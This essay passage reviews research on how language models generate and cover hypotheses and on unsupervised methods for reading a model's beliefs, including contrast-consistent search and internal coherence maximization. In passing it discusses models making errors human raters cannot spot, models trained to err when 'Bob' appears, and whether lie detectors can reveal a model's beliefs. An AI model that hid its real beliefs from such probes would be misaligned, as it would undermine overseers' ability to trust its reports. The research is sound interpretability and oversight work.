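A model can have perfect validity and still miss most of the answers if it strongly favours a few of them. Chen and colleagues put a limit on how many it will find. Suppose that every proposal is valid, and that K favoured hypotheses have a total probability of α on each draw. If the model makes N independent draws, the expected number of different hypotheses it finds is at most

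K + N(1 − α).

The K in the formula allows for finding every favoured hypothesis. For each other hypothesis, the chance of finding it at least once in N draws is at most N times its probability on a single draw. These single-draw probabilities add up to 1 − α, so the expected number of other hypotheses found is at most N(1 − α).

If a model puts 99 per cent of its probability on five hypotheses, 100 draws will produce, on average, at most 5 + 100 × 0.01 = 6 different hypotheses. If there are 160 in all, that is less than 4 per cent of them. Even with 1,000 draws, the average is at most 15. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a million will typically take about a million draws to appear, and one with a probability of zero will never appear.

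This explains how coverage can stay low, but it does not fit all the results. The formula assumes that each draw is independent. If a model drew independently from 160 equally likely graphs, it would find only about 63 per cent of them in 160 draws, because it would often repeat graphs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than that, and Grok-4 did slightly worse. On the smaller causal problems, the three models found over 99 per cent, which would be practically impossible with independent draws.

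Chen and colleagues' task definitions give the model its earlier proposals each time, so the models could avoid some repetition. The results with 160 graphs therefore show that the models often repeated themselves despite having a record of their earlier answers. They do not show that the models favoured a handful of graphs.

On the hardest Boolean task, Chen and colleagues tripled the number of proposals for three models. Claude Opus 4's recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points, while GPT-4o's fell by 1.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 9.9. Extra independent draws could not lower the expected number of finds, so the falls must come from chance differences between runs or from changes in the proposals as a run gets longer. Recovery varied widely from problem to problem, so chance could explain all three changes. There was no sign of a large gain from the extra proposals. Changing the settings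 that control how random a model's output is also made no consistent difference.

### The neglect of complicated hypotheses

Most of the formulas the models missed were long. Chen and colleagues call a formula simple if it has at most three operators, such as "and" or "not", and complex if it has four or five. On the hardest Boolean task, GPT-5 recovered 68 per cent of the simple formulas, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 67 per cent. None of the seven models recovered any of the complex ones.

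They then asked the models for formulas of each length in turn. Four of the seven models did better and the other three did worse. GPT-4o's overall recovery rose from 5.1 to 14.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4's from 17.9 to 25.6 per cent, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 25.6 to 6.4 per cent. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse, because they had fewer attempts left for the simple formulas they were good at finding.

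The gains on complex formulas were small. Grok-4 rose from 0 to 17.2 per cent, and three other models rose from 0 to 3.4 per cent, probably a single formula each. The researchers also divided the attempts according to how many correct answers there were of each length, which someone investigating an open question would not know.

In another test, three models had to explain their reasoning as they listed formulas that fitted a single observation. Of the 40 such formulas, GPT-4o found nine, with the explanation that it had covered the possibilities systematically. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 and Grok-4 found 22, and both stopped with the explanation that they had listed enough. This resembles the students' mistake with the pruned trees, although Chen and colleagues classified the explanations only by searching for phrases such as "all possible" and "sufficient".

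However, a model can omit a formula without overlooking an explanation in the ordinary sense. Two yes-or-no traits have four combinations, so there are 16 possible rules for what the offspring will be like. One observation rules out half of them, so the 40 formulas can make at most eight different sets of predictions. Chen and colleagues count "mother and father" and "father and mother" as one formula, but count "mother" and "mother and (mother or father)" as two, although these also always agree. There is some reason to count them separately, since two biological mechanisms can produce the same result, but a model that gives only the shorter formula has not overlooked a different prediction.

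Models do not always give the simplest explanation, either. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave models facts about invented categories and asked for hypotheses to explain some observations. If rats and squirrels both turn out to be mammals, the hypothesis that all rodents are mammals is simpler than a separate claim about each animal. The models, which included the newer GPT-5.4, often found hypotheses that explained all the observations but were not the simplest. This does not conflict with the earlier result, because a short formula is simple in a different sense from a general claim that replaces several narrow ones.

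### Newer models and open questions

The seven models tested in HypoSpace date from May 2024 to August 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. On the causal task with six parts, GPT-4o, the oldest, recovered 6.7 per cent of the answers, while GPT-5, the newest, recovered 99.2 per cent. The figures for 160 graphs are therefore a poor guide to how current models would perform. A model that can write and run code could also list all 160 graphs with a short program.

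No program can list every possible theory of heredity or of matter. HypoSpace defines in advance what an explanation consists of, either arrows between six named parts or a formula with at most five operators, so a model can find the answers by working through the combinations. Nobody had given Darwin a set of parts from which to build a common-cause theory. A model could have perfect coverage in HypoSpace and still miss an idea that requires new concepts, and a scientist who has a good new idea might do badly at listing 160 graphs.

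Researchers can measure how varied a model's suggestions are even without a complete list to compare them with. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with two ordinary ways of asking, only 86 to 98 of 150 suggested solutions to each research problem were distinct, and they came from only seven or eight fields. This was so even though one of the two ways explicitly asked for solutions from other fields. The solutions were more varied when the model searched for analogies first. These counts measure how much the model repeats itself, but they don't show whether it found most of the good solutions or a tiny fraction of them.

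*Before the Action* (2026) scores hypotheses about open situations by whether they cover several distinct directions and whether the evidence supports them. A grader can notice that two hypotheses are equivalent or that an obvious one is missing, but probably won't notice that a hypothesis is missing if they haven't thought of it either. More variety also isn't always better. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counts different solutions that pass an automatic check, but notes that a passing solution may still be risky or costly to carry out.

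*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) compares how often a model's top answer is acceptable with how often any of its sampled answers is. The second figure is generally higher, so the model often produces an acceptable answer but ranks it too low. Better ranking would help in those cases, but it can't help when none of the sampled answers is acceptable.

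Covering everything may also conflict with avoiding mistakes. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) considers a program that sees examples from an unknown infinite set and must eventually produce only members of that set. For some collections of possible sets, any program that does this must leave arbitrarily large regions of the true set thinly covered. Because the theorem is about infinite sets, it does not explain why a model misses some of 160 graphs, but it does mean that better training could not remove every gap.

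Evidence can sometimes show that a lot is bad by ruling out every hypothesis in it. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026), a program tries to learn the meanings of invented words by eliminating rules that do not fit the scenes it observes. The researchers chose two words whose true rules were not on its list. In all 30 runs for each word, the program left the word unresolved instead of settling on a false meaning. When it had eliminated every rule, the researchers asked a language model to propose up to five new rules, which they tested against all the earlier observations and four additional ones. With this help, the program resolved more of the difficult words.

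This worked because the observations contradicted every rule on the list. If a false rule had fit all the observations, nothing would have prompted the program to ask for more rules, and further observations would have helped only if one contradicted that rule. Unconceived alternatives are hardest to detect in this situation, when the accepted theory fits every observation so far.

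## Searching a language model for the most consistent belief feature

Researchers who try to read a language model's beliefs from its activations can face the same difficulty, because a probe may pass every check they run and still detect something other than belief.

Researchers look for beliefs in a language model's activations because what the model writes is an unreliable guide to what it has learned. A model trained to imitate people will sometimes repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may make errors that the raters cannot spot. Training a probe on labelled statements doesn't help where nobody knows the right labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to find a model's knowledge without using labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), searches the activations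 for a feature that obeys certain rules of consistency that truth obeys, such as that a statement and its denial are never both true. They thought that few other features in a model would obey these rules.

### How contrast-consistent search works

The method has five steps:

1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and make two texts from each, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". Exactly one text in each pair is true.
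2. Run the model on every text and record its activations at the end of the text.
3. Normalise the activations. From each "Yes" text's activations, subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts, and do the same for the "No" texts.
4. Set up a probe that turns the normalised activations of a text into a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.
5. Adjust the probe's weights until its scores are as consistent and confident as possible.

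The texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and normalisation is supposed to remove the difference in wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one activation is 10 for texts ending in "Yes" and 0 for texts ending in "No", plus 1 if the text is true and minus 1 if it is false. For "Are cats mammals?", the activation is 11 with "Yes" and −1 with "No". For "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", it is 9 with "Yes" and 1 with "No". The "Yes" texts average 10 and the "No" texts average 0. Subtracting each group's average leaves 1 and −1 for the cats and −1 and 1 for the sum, so the remaining values depend only on whether the text is true.

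Training minimises a *loss*, a number that is lower the better the scores meet the two requirements. If y is the score of the "Yes" text and n the score of the "No" text, the loss for one question is

[y − (1 − n)]² + [min(y, n)]²,

and the total loss is the average over all the questions. The left-hand term measures inconsistency and is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The right-hand term measures lack of confidence and is zero when the lower score is 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Without the confidence term, a probe could reach zero by giving every text 0.5. Without the consistency term, it could do so by giving every text 0.

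The method answers "Yes" to a question if the average of y and 1 − n is above 0.5. This average is not the model's degree of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 have almost none, so training pushes the probe's scores towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model may be.

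The loss also doesn't determine which group of texts is the true one. A probe that gives every true text 1 and every false text 0 has zero loss, but so does a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave more correct answers on the test questions. This uses one bit of information from the labels and prevents any probe from scoring below 50 per cent. They suggested that conjunctions could identify the true group without labels, and Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used them this way in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. If a probe puts two statements in different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group where the probe puts the joint statement should therefore be the false one.

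### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models, dating from 2019 to 2021, on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten sets. Across the other five, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of the questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time, after an adjustment that made each model give both answers equally often. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' own answers and those probes. CCS beat T5's own answers by nearly 13 percentage points but did about two points worse than RoBERTa's.

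In another test they tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. Most of the models were hardly affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. So at least in this case, the probe was detecting something other than the model's output.

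Burns and colleagues took care to use equal numbers of questions with each answer, which someone without labels could not do. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail when the true answers are unbalanced.

### Burns's argument that there are few candidates

CCS produces one feature, and Collin Burns saw that it might be the wrong one. A future model that knew more than people, but had still learned by predicting human text, would presumably represent what a person would say as well as what is so. Both are *truth-like features*, meaning features that obey the consistency rules truth obeys. In a companion argument to the paper, he gave reasons to think that researchers could still find the model's own belief:

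1. The model will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features.
2. Researchers can list them all, for instance by repeating the search and requiring each new feature to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. One feature on the list will be the model's own belief.
4. Researchers can pick it out, without labels, using a few more bits of information.

Each bit halves the list, so three bits are enough to pick one feature out of eight. Burns imagined needing one to three bits, and thought that even ten, enough to pick one out of 1,024, would probably not be very different.

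Burns expected a short list of truth-like features because most would not be useful enough for the model to represent. On a random question, it may help to represent whether an answer is true and whether a person would think so, but hardly whether Bill Gates would think so. To tell the model's belief from its representation of what a person would say, he suggested using questions that are too hard for people. The probability for "what a person would say" should be near 50 per cent on these, while the probability for the model's own belief should be closer to 0 or 100 per cent if the model knows the answers. One reader objected that people are often confident and wrong. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion.

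Burns never mentions van Fraassen, but his claim that the model's belief will be on the list is a form of privilege, since it assumes that the search tends to put the right feature in the lot. He argued that if a model is given a series of hard questions with correct answers, it should predict that the next answer will be correct too, which requires it to track what is correct. This is more specific than the arguments for privilege that van Fraassen rejected, but it has a weakness similar to that of the evolutionary argument. Training favours features that have helped to predict text so far, and on questions that no human writer could answer, the truth will seldom have helped. Burns allowed for this by adding that researchers might have to modify the model or its prompts. With that allowance, he put the probability that a superhuman model would represent truth in the required way at about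 75 to 80 per cent.

Extra bits cannot help if the feature for the model's own belief is missing from the list. Suppose the list contains what a typical person would say, what a scientist would say, what a conspiracy theorist would say and what an imaginary superhuman adviser would say. Two bits are enough to pick one of the four, whether or not the model's own belief is among them. Hard questions would probably favour the adviser, since only the adviser would answer them confidently. If the model's belief has a 60 per cent chance of being on the list, even a perfect procedure for choosing from the list will find it only 60 per cent of the time.

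The belief could be missing for several reasons. The model might not compute whether a given sentence is true, a possibility that Burns took seriously. Or it might compute this but represent the result in a form that the probe cannot read. Burns guessed that the models of the time represented roughly what a person would say is true and nothing more. If he was right, no search could have found a separate belief feature in them.

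### Whether truth is simple to read

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had helped to pose the problem of getting models to report what they know, thought the argument depended on how simply a model represents truth. CCS normally uses a *linear* probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. He argued that if such a probe can read truth, then reading it is much simpler than working out answers that merely look true, and further consistency checks would easily rule out features that only resemble truth. He therefore worried less than others about such features.

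But the same simplicity would help a probe trained with labels. Christiano concluded that the main issue was whether "report the truth" is a simpler rule than "give whatever answer minimises the loss", rather than whether to use labels. He thought it more likely than not that it would be simpler, at least until models were some way past human level. He was less sure about matters that a model understands and people don't, because he saw no clear reason why the model should represent human-language claims about them so simply.

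His point bears on two steps of explanatory inference, forming the lot and ranking it. A linear probe limits the lot to features that a weighted sum can detect, so it leaves out a belief in any other form. Burns noted that more flexible probes can also work, but they add more rivals to the lot. Simplicity then also has to help with the ranking, by making training settle on truth before it finds something more contrived. Researchers can test this claim one model at a time, unlike Smart's appeal to a simple universe.

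### Any yes-or-no feature can have a perfect score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself gives no reason to expect truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It could be the right answer, the opinion of a person called Alice, or the result of a coin toss. Now take a probe that gives the "Yes" text the score h and the "No" text the score 1 − h. The loss is

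[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0 + 0,

since either h or 1 − h must be 0. The average of y and 1 − n is h, so the probe answers every question exactly as the rule does.

Four questions are enough to see this. Alice, in this invented example, is right about cats and arithmetic but wrong about geography.

| Question | True answer | Scores if the probe follows the truth ("Yes" text, "No" text) | Alice's answer | Scores if the probe follows Alice ("Yes" text, "No" text) | Loss in either case |
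|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | Yes | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0, 1 | No | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is the earth flat? | No | 0, 1 | Yes | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Rome in Italy? | Yes | 1, 0 | No | 0, 1 | 0 |

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer the four questions, and all of them have zero loss. One of the 16 is to answer "Yes" every time, which a probe can do just by checking the last word of the text.

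More consistency rules would remove some of these patterns but not Alice's. Researchers could add the statement "Cats are mammals and the earth is flat" and require a probe to count it as true only if it counts both parts as true. A probe that followed coin tosses would soon break this rule. Alice believes both parts, so if she reasons correctly she also believes the whole statement, and a probe that follows her beliefs would still score perfectly.

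Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for scores in between. For any probe and any pattern of answers, there is another probe that has the same loss and gives those answers. The new probe replaces both scores with 1 minus their value on each question where the original probe's answer differs from the desired one. If the scores for "Is the earth flat?" are 0.9 and 0.2, the original probe answers "Yes". Changing them to 0.1 and 0.8 turns the answer into "No", and their sum still differs from 1 by 0.1. The proof requires a small correction to the confidence term in the loss, which originally rewarded scores near 0 but not scores near 1.

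This problem differs from a bad lot because the truth is among the candidates in the table. But the loss ranks it no higher than its rivals, so something else has to determine which probe is chosen.

### Which probe training finds

The theorems show that perfect rivals exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues make this clear and add that a linear probe may not be able to express a given rival at all. A probe with more weights than texts to score can usually fit almost any pattern of answers to the training questions, but an arbitrary pattern will not carry over to new questions. To work on new questions, the probe has to use something the model represents. Which feature it learns depends on factors such as the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues expected it to be the most salient one.

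The main tests used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and film reviews that were either positive or negative. Each pair of texts contained the same review, called positive in one text and negative in the other. In one experiment, the word "Banana" was added to the end of half the pairs, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. Each probe was trained 50 times from different random starting weights. The label-free methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50 per cent, no better than chance. A substantial number of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

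To do this, a probe has to respond to a combination of words. It must give a high score to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low score to the other two combinations. If it gave a high score to every text ending in "Banana", both texts in a pair would get the same score and the loss would be large. Normalisation removes the average difference between "positive" and "negative" texts but leaves these combinations in place. So the winning probe was consistent in exactly the way the loss requires.

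A probe trained with labels could still detect the reviews' real sentiment, so the lot of candidate features included the right one. The search selected a more salient feature instead.

In a more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a prompt that described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then presented a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. A model further trained to follow instructions was more resistant to this effect, but it showed the same pattern once the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

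The natural explanation is that the probes found the model's representation of what Alice believes. But the prompt contains the word "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer, and Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that the probe may only be detecting whether the two words match. Both explanations fit the results equally well, so the experiment shows that CCS can miss the right answer, but not that it found a belief.

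A third experiment avoids this problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the text being classified. The task was to choose the topic of a short text. The prompt gave examples in which Alice answered correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The rest gave the right answer, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. Two other label-free methods also mostly gave the right answer, so Alice's view wasn't always the more salient one.

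The prompt affected the results even when nobody had planted a distraction. Farquhar and colleagues used questions designed around common misconceptions, and found that accuracy on Chinchilla improved when they told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. They argue that such instructions should make no difference to a method that detects knowledge. The instructions may have changed what the model was representing rather than how well the probe read it, but then a researcher needs to know which prompt brings out the model's own view, and the loss doesn't identify that prompt.

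### What consistency contributes

If consistency were the reason CCS finds the truth, methods that ignore it should do worse. One such method, *principal component analysis*, doesn't use the CCS loss. It finds the direction in which the differences between the activations of the two texts in each pair vary most. Farquhar and colleagues note that it was still about 97 per cent as accurate as CCS in the original paper's experiments.

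CCS and principal component analysis also tend to give the same answers. Two methods that are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently will agree on 68 per cent of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In every case Farquhar and colleagues tested, CCS and principal component analysis agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. They conclude that the consistency condition has little effect, and that future methods with different motivations may well have the same faults.

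That conclusion is a little too strong. Let u and v be the scores that some direction gives to the "Yes" and "No" texts. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

average of u² + average of v² − 2 × average of uv.

The squares are large when the scores are far from zero, which is a kind of confidence. The last term adds to the total when u and v have opposite signs, which is a kind of consistency. So a method that looks for the largest variance in these differences rewards much the same things as the CCS loss. The comparison shows that the special loss adds little once the researcher has built the pairs. Most of the result comes from the pairs, which make a question's answer one of the main differences between texts.

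### One feature or twenty

Burns's plan requires a short list of candidates, and Roger (2023) tried to find out how long the list was in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He ran CCS 20 times, requiring each new probe to use a direction at right angles to the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, average accuracy was 92 per cent in the first round and 91 in the second, and it declined only slightly over all 20. Combinations of these probes often worked too. If each probe can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, candidates, and choosing one would take at least 20 bits.

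The designers of CCS replied that 20 directions need not be 20 different features. Suppose a model has two activations, and that true statements lie near the point (1, 1) and false ones near (−1, −1). A probe that looks only at the first activation sorts them perfectly, and so does one that looks only at the second. The two probes give the same answers even though their directions are at right angles. Roger himself found that after he removed a single direction, from the average false statement to the average true one, later probes were only about 50 per cent accurate. The designers took this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature.

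Counting directions does exaggerate the number of candidates, because two probes that are correct 92 and 91 per cent of the time can disagree on at most 17 per cent of the questions. But the experiment does not show that there is only one candidate. "True" and "what an educated person would say" give nearly the same answers to questions from standard tests, and would differ only on questions that educated people get wrong. To count the candidates that matter, researchers would need to compare the probes' answers to those questions.

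Two other findings from the same experiments weaken the original evidence. Untrained probes with random weights reached an average of 75 per cent on some easy sets of questions, partly because a probe that is usually wrong is counted as usually right. CCS was still clearly better, but its results there should be compared with 75 per cent rather than 50. Roger also found that the trained probes' loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss a probe gets by giving every text a score of 0.4. The winning probe may therefore not be consistent outside its training questions. The designers replied that they cared more about correct answers, and that researchers could include the hard questions in the training set, since training needs no labels.

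### Consistent features that are not truth

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The loss was very low, at 0.003 in the best case, but accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. In two of the three layers they examined, the probe had learned to detect negation, although they had normalised the activations to prevent this. In one of these layers, its average score was 0.99 for statements without a negation and 0.01 for statements with one. In the third layer, the probe reached a low loss in some other way, and its accuracy was 50.2 per cent.

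They also argue that no consistency test could isolate truth. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1. A probe might therefore have learned "true and commonly believed" instead of "true". Checking every law of probability would rule out some properties but leave many others.

The property "true and commonly believed" can break the rule that the scores for a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Suppose most people believe that bats are blind. "Bats can see" is then true but not commonly believed, and "Bats cannot see" is false, so a probe that applied this property to both statements would give each a score of 0. To satisfy the rule, it would have to treat negated statements differently, though the probes in LLaMA evidently could identify which statements were negated. Another of their examples,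 "most people believe it", is a more serious rival. It gives "Bats cannot see" a score of 1 and "Bats can see" a score of 0, and it satisfies the rule on every question about which most people have an opinion.

Training on labelled statements does not remove the difficulty. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on labelled statements about other subjects. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of a set of scientific statements, but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated statements of the same kind. Training a probe this way requires statements whose truth or falsity is beyond dispute, and among those, the true ones are nearly always the ones found in textbooks.

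Even a probe that is always right may not have found a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by listening to his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts draw on information from the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe can extract the right answer from activations that the model uses in some other way. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, distinguishes between showing that information can be recovered from a system and showing that the system uses it. To establish that a feature is the model's belief, researchers would have to show that changing it changes what the model does.

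### Possible rivals and actual ones

A defender of CCS could say that the rivals matter only if they are plausible. Iranzo gave van Fraassen a similar answer, and Wu makes the point about models. If an alternative is possible, the evidence does not entail the conclusion, but what we know about a particular system may still favour one reading.

This is a good reply to the theorems taken alone. Most of the rivals they allow are arbitrary patterns of answers that we have no reason to expect a model to represent. They resemble the recipes for empirically equivalent theories that Stanford set aside when he looked for serious alternatives. There was also positive evidence for CCS. It worked on many kinds of question, and Roger found that a single probe could do nearly as well on all the sets together as a separate probe for each, which would not happen if the probe had found an arbitrary pattern.

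The reply is much weaker against the rivals that people have already proposed. A model trained on human text is likely to represent "what an educated person would say", and this feature would explain high accuracy on standard questions just as well as "what the model believes" does. The test with misleading prompts counts against the hypothesis that the probe reads the model's next word, but it does not separate these two features, because an educated person would also have ignored the wrong answers at the start of the prompt. To favour belief over this rival, researchers need cases in which the two are known to differ, and the original tests included none.

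Farquhar and colleagues think there are many such rivals. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in various superstitions helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth, so new consistency rules would not rule them out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore reject Burns's idea that researchers could list the candidates and pick out the right one.

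Burns made the narrower claim that only a few truth-like features would be represented *consistently*, on questions of every kind. Alice's opinion is salient when the prompt mentions Alice, and presumably absent otherwise. A researcher could therefore vary the prompt and keep only the features that appear every time. This might remove Alice's opinion, but it would not remove a view that is useful nearly everywhere, such as what most people think. It would also remove the model's own belief if that is salient only under certain prompts, and the experiment with common misconceptions gives some reason to worry about this.

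There is also some evidence that models can keep the truth separate from a character's views. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) reports that probes could recover correct answers from models trained to make mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. This makes it more likely that the right feature is in the lot, but it does not help rank that feature above its rivals. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) still finds that lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

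The "Banana" and Alice experiments show that the search can select a salient rival feature, but the researchers put those rivals there. In ordinary data, the most salient feature may often be the truth, as it seems to have been for the plain film reviews. Researchers can check this if they already know the answers. On questions that nobody can answer, they can't tell from a low loss whether the probe has found the model's belief or someone else's.

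## Label-free training and tests in which other features compete with truth

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature can get a perfect score from contrast-consistent search (CCS). Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem by adding a requirement. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), looks for a set of true/false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The idea is that labels are easy to predict from one another when they all follow a single concept the model understands, such as mathematical correctness.

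ICM uses the model's predictions and doesn't need a probe. It produces labelled examples, which researchers can use to train the model further or put in a prompt to show the model what to do.

### How internal coherence maximization works

Wen and colleagues illustrate the method with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. ICM gives a set of labels D the score

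U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

To calculate P(D), one hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other statements with their labels, and notes the probability it gives to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, and α is a weight, which Wen and colleagues initially set at 50. With invented probabilities, three ways of labelling the statements would score as follows:

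| Labels | Probability of each label given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.5 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the middle row are consistent but follow no concept. Consistency alone also allows trivial answers. In the maths task, the consistency rule is that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be true, so labelling every answer false satisfies it.

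Predictability alone allows trivial answers too. If every other label is "True", the hidden one is easy to guess. In the table, labelling everything true wins despite the penalty for contradictions, which counts each contradictory pair twice. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score did leave many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
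2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the labels so far.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the changes if they raise the total score. If they lower it, keep them with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows and as the search goes on.
5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

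Early on, accepting some changes that lower the score helps the search escape a poor start. With the published settings, the search has a 61 per cent chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, and about a 2 per cent chance at the thousandth.

One can read ICM as inference to the best explanation, although Wen and colleagues do not describe it that way. Each set of labels is a hypothesis about which statements are true, and the score ranks the sets that the search visits. The sets it visits depend on the concepts the model uses to predict labels, so these concepts determine which hypotheses are in the lot.

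The ranking favours simplicity. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves, for a closely related measure, that maximising coherence is the same as finding the labels with the shortest description. In an ideal code, a label that the model predicts with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, while one with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit. The ranking therefore favours the truth only if the truth is an especially simple pattern for the model, and a consistent set of misconceptions may be just as simple.

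### Matching human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on models from Meta's Llama 3 family. The tasks were to judge solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the percentage of test examples the models got right with labels from three sources, and the best result from a CCS probe:

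| Task | Existing labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | not reported |

The existing labels were the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each came from a single human annotator. ICM came within about a point of the correct labels and beat the annotators' labels. People got only about 60 per cent of the gender questions right, so human labels would have been a poor guide to the ability ICM brought out on that task.

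The researchers also used ICM to help train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies by which reply was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained the assistant to earn high scores. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, produced these evaluation scores, so they measure what that model rewards, which may differ from the truth.

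The results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake. They repeated the work using files with the labels deleted, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code.

### Simpler methods do nearly as well

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which parts of ICM matter. They first put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. This alone recovered 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between the model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. The examples show the model what the task is and what form an answer takes, although their random labels can't teach it which answers are right.

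They did better with *bootstrapping*, in which the model labels some examples unaided and then labels the next batch with those labels in its prompt. When they also removed contradictions from each batch, bootstrapping recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. Bootstrapping never optimises mutual predictability directly, although its labels probably tend to be predictable from one another. ICM's success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that its particular score is a good guide to truth.

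Shrivastava and colleagues also increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. At this size, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but the simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell almost to chance accuracy. The researchers did not test ICM on the larger set.

They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA leaks information about the answers. The rule requires two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their correct labels match. For example, one question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg must be either all true or all false. A model that recognises one of them as false can then label the other three correctly without judging them separately. ICM's near parity with correct labels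 is therefore more impressive on GSM8K, where the rule only compares the numerical answers.

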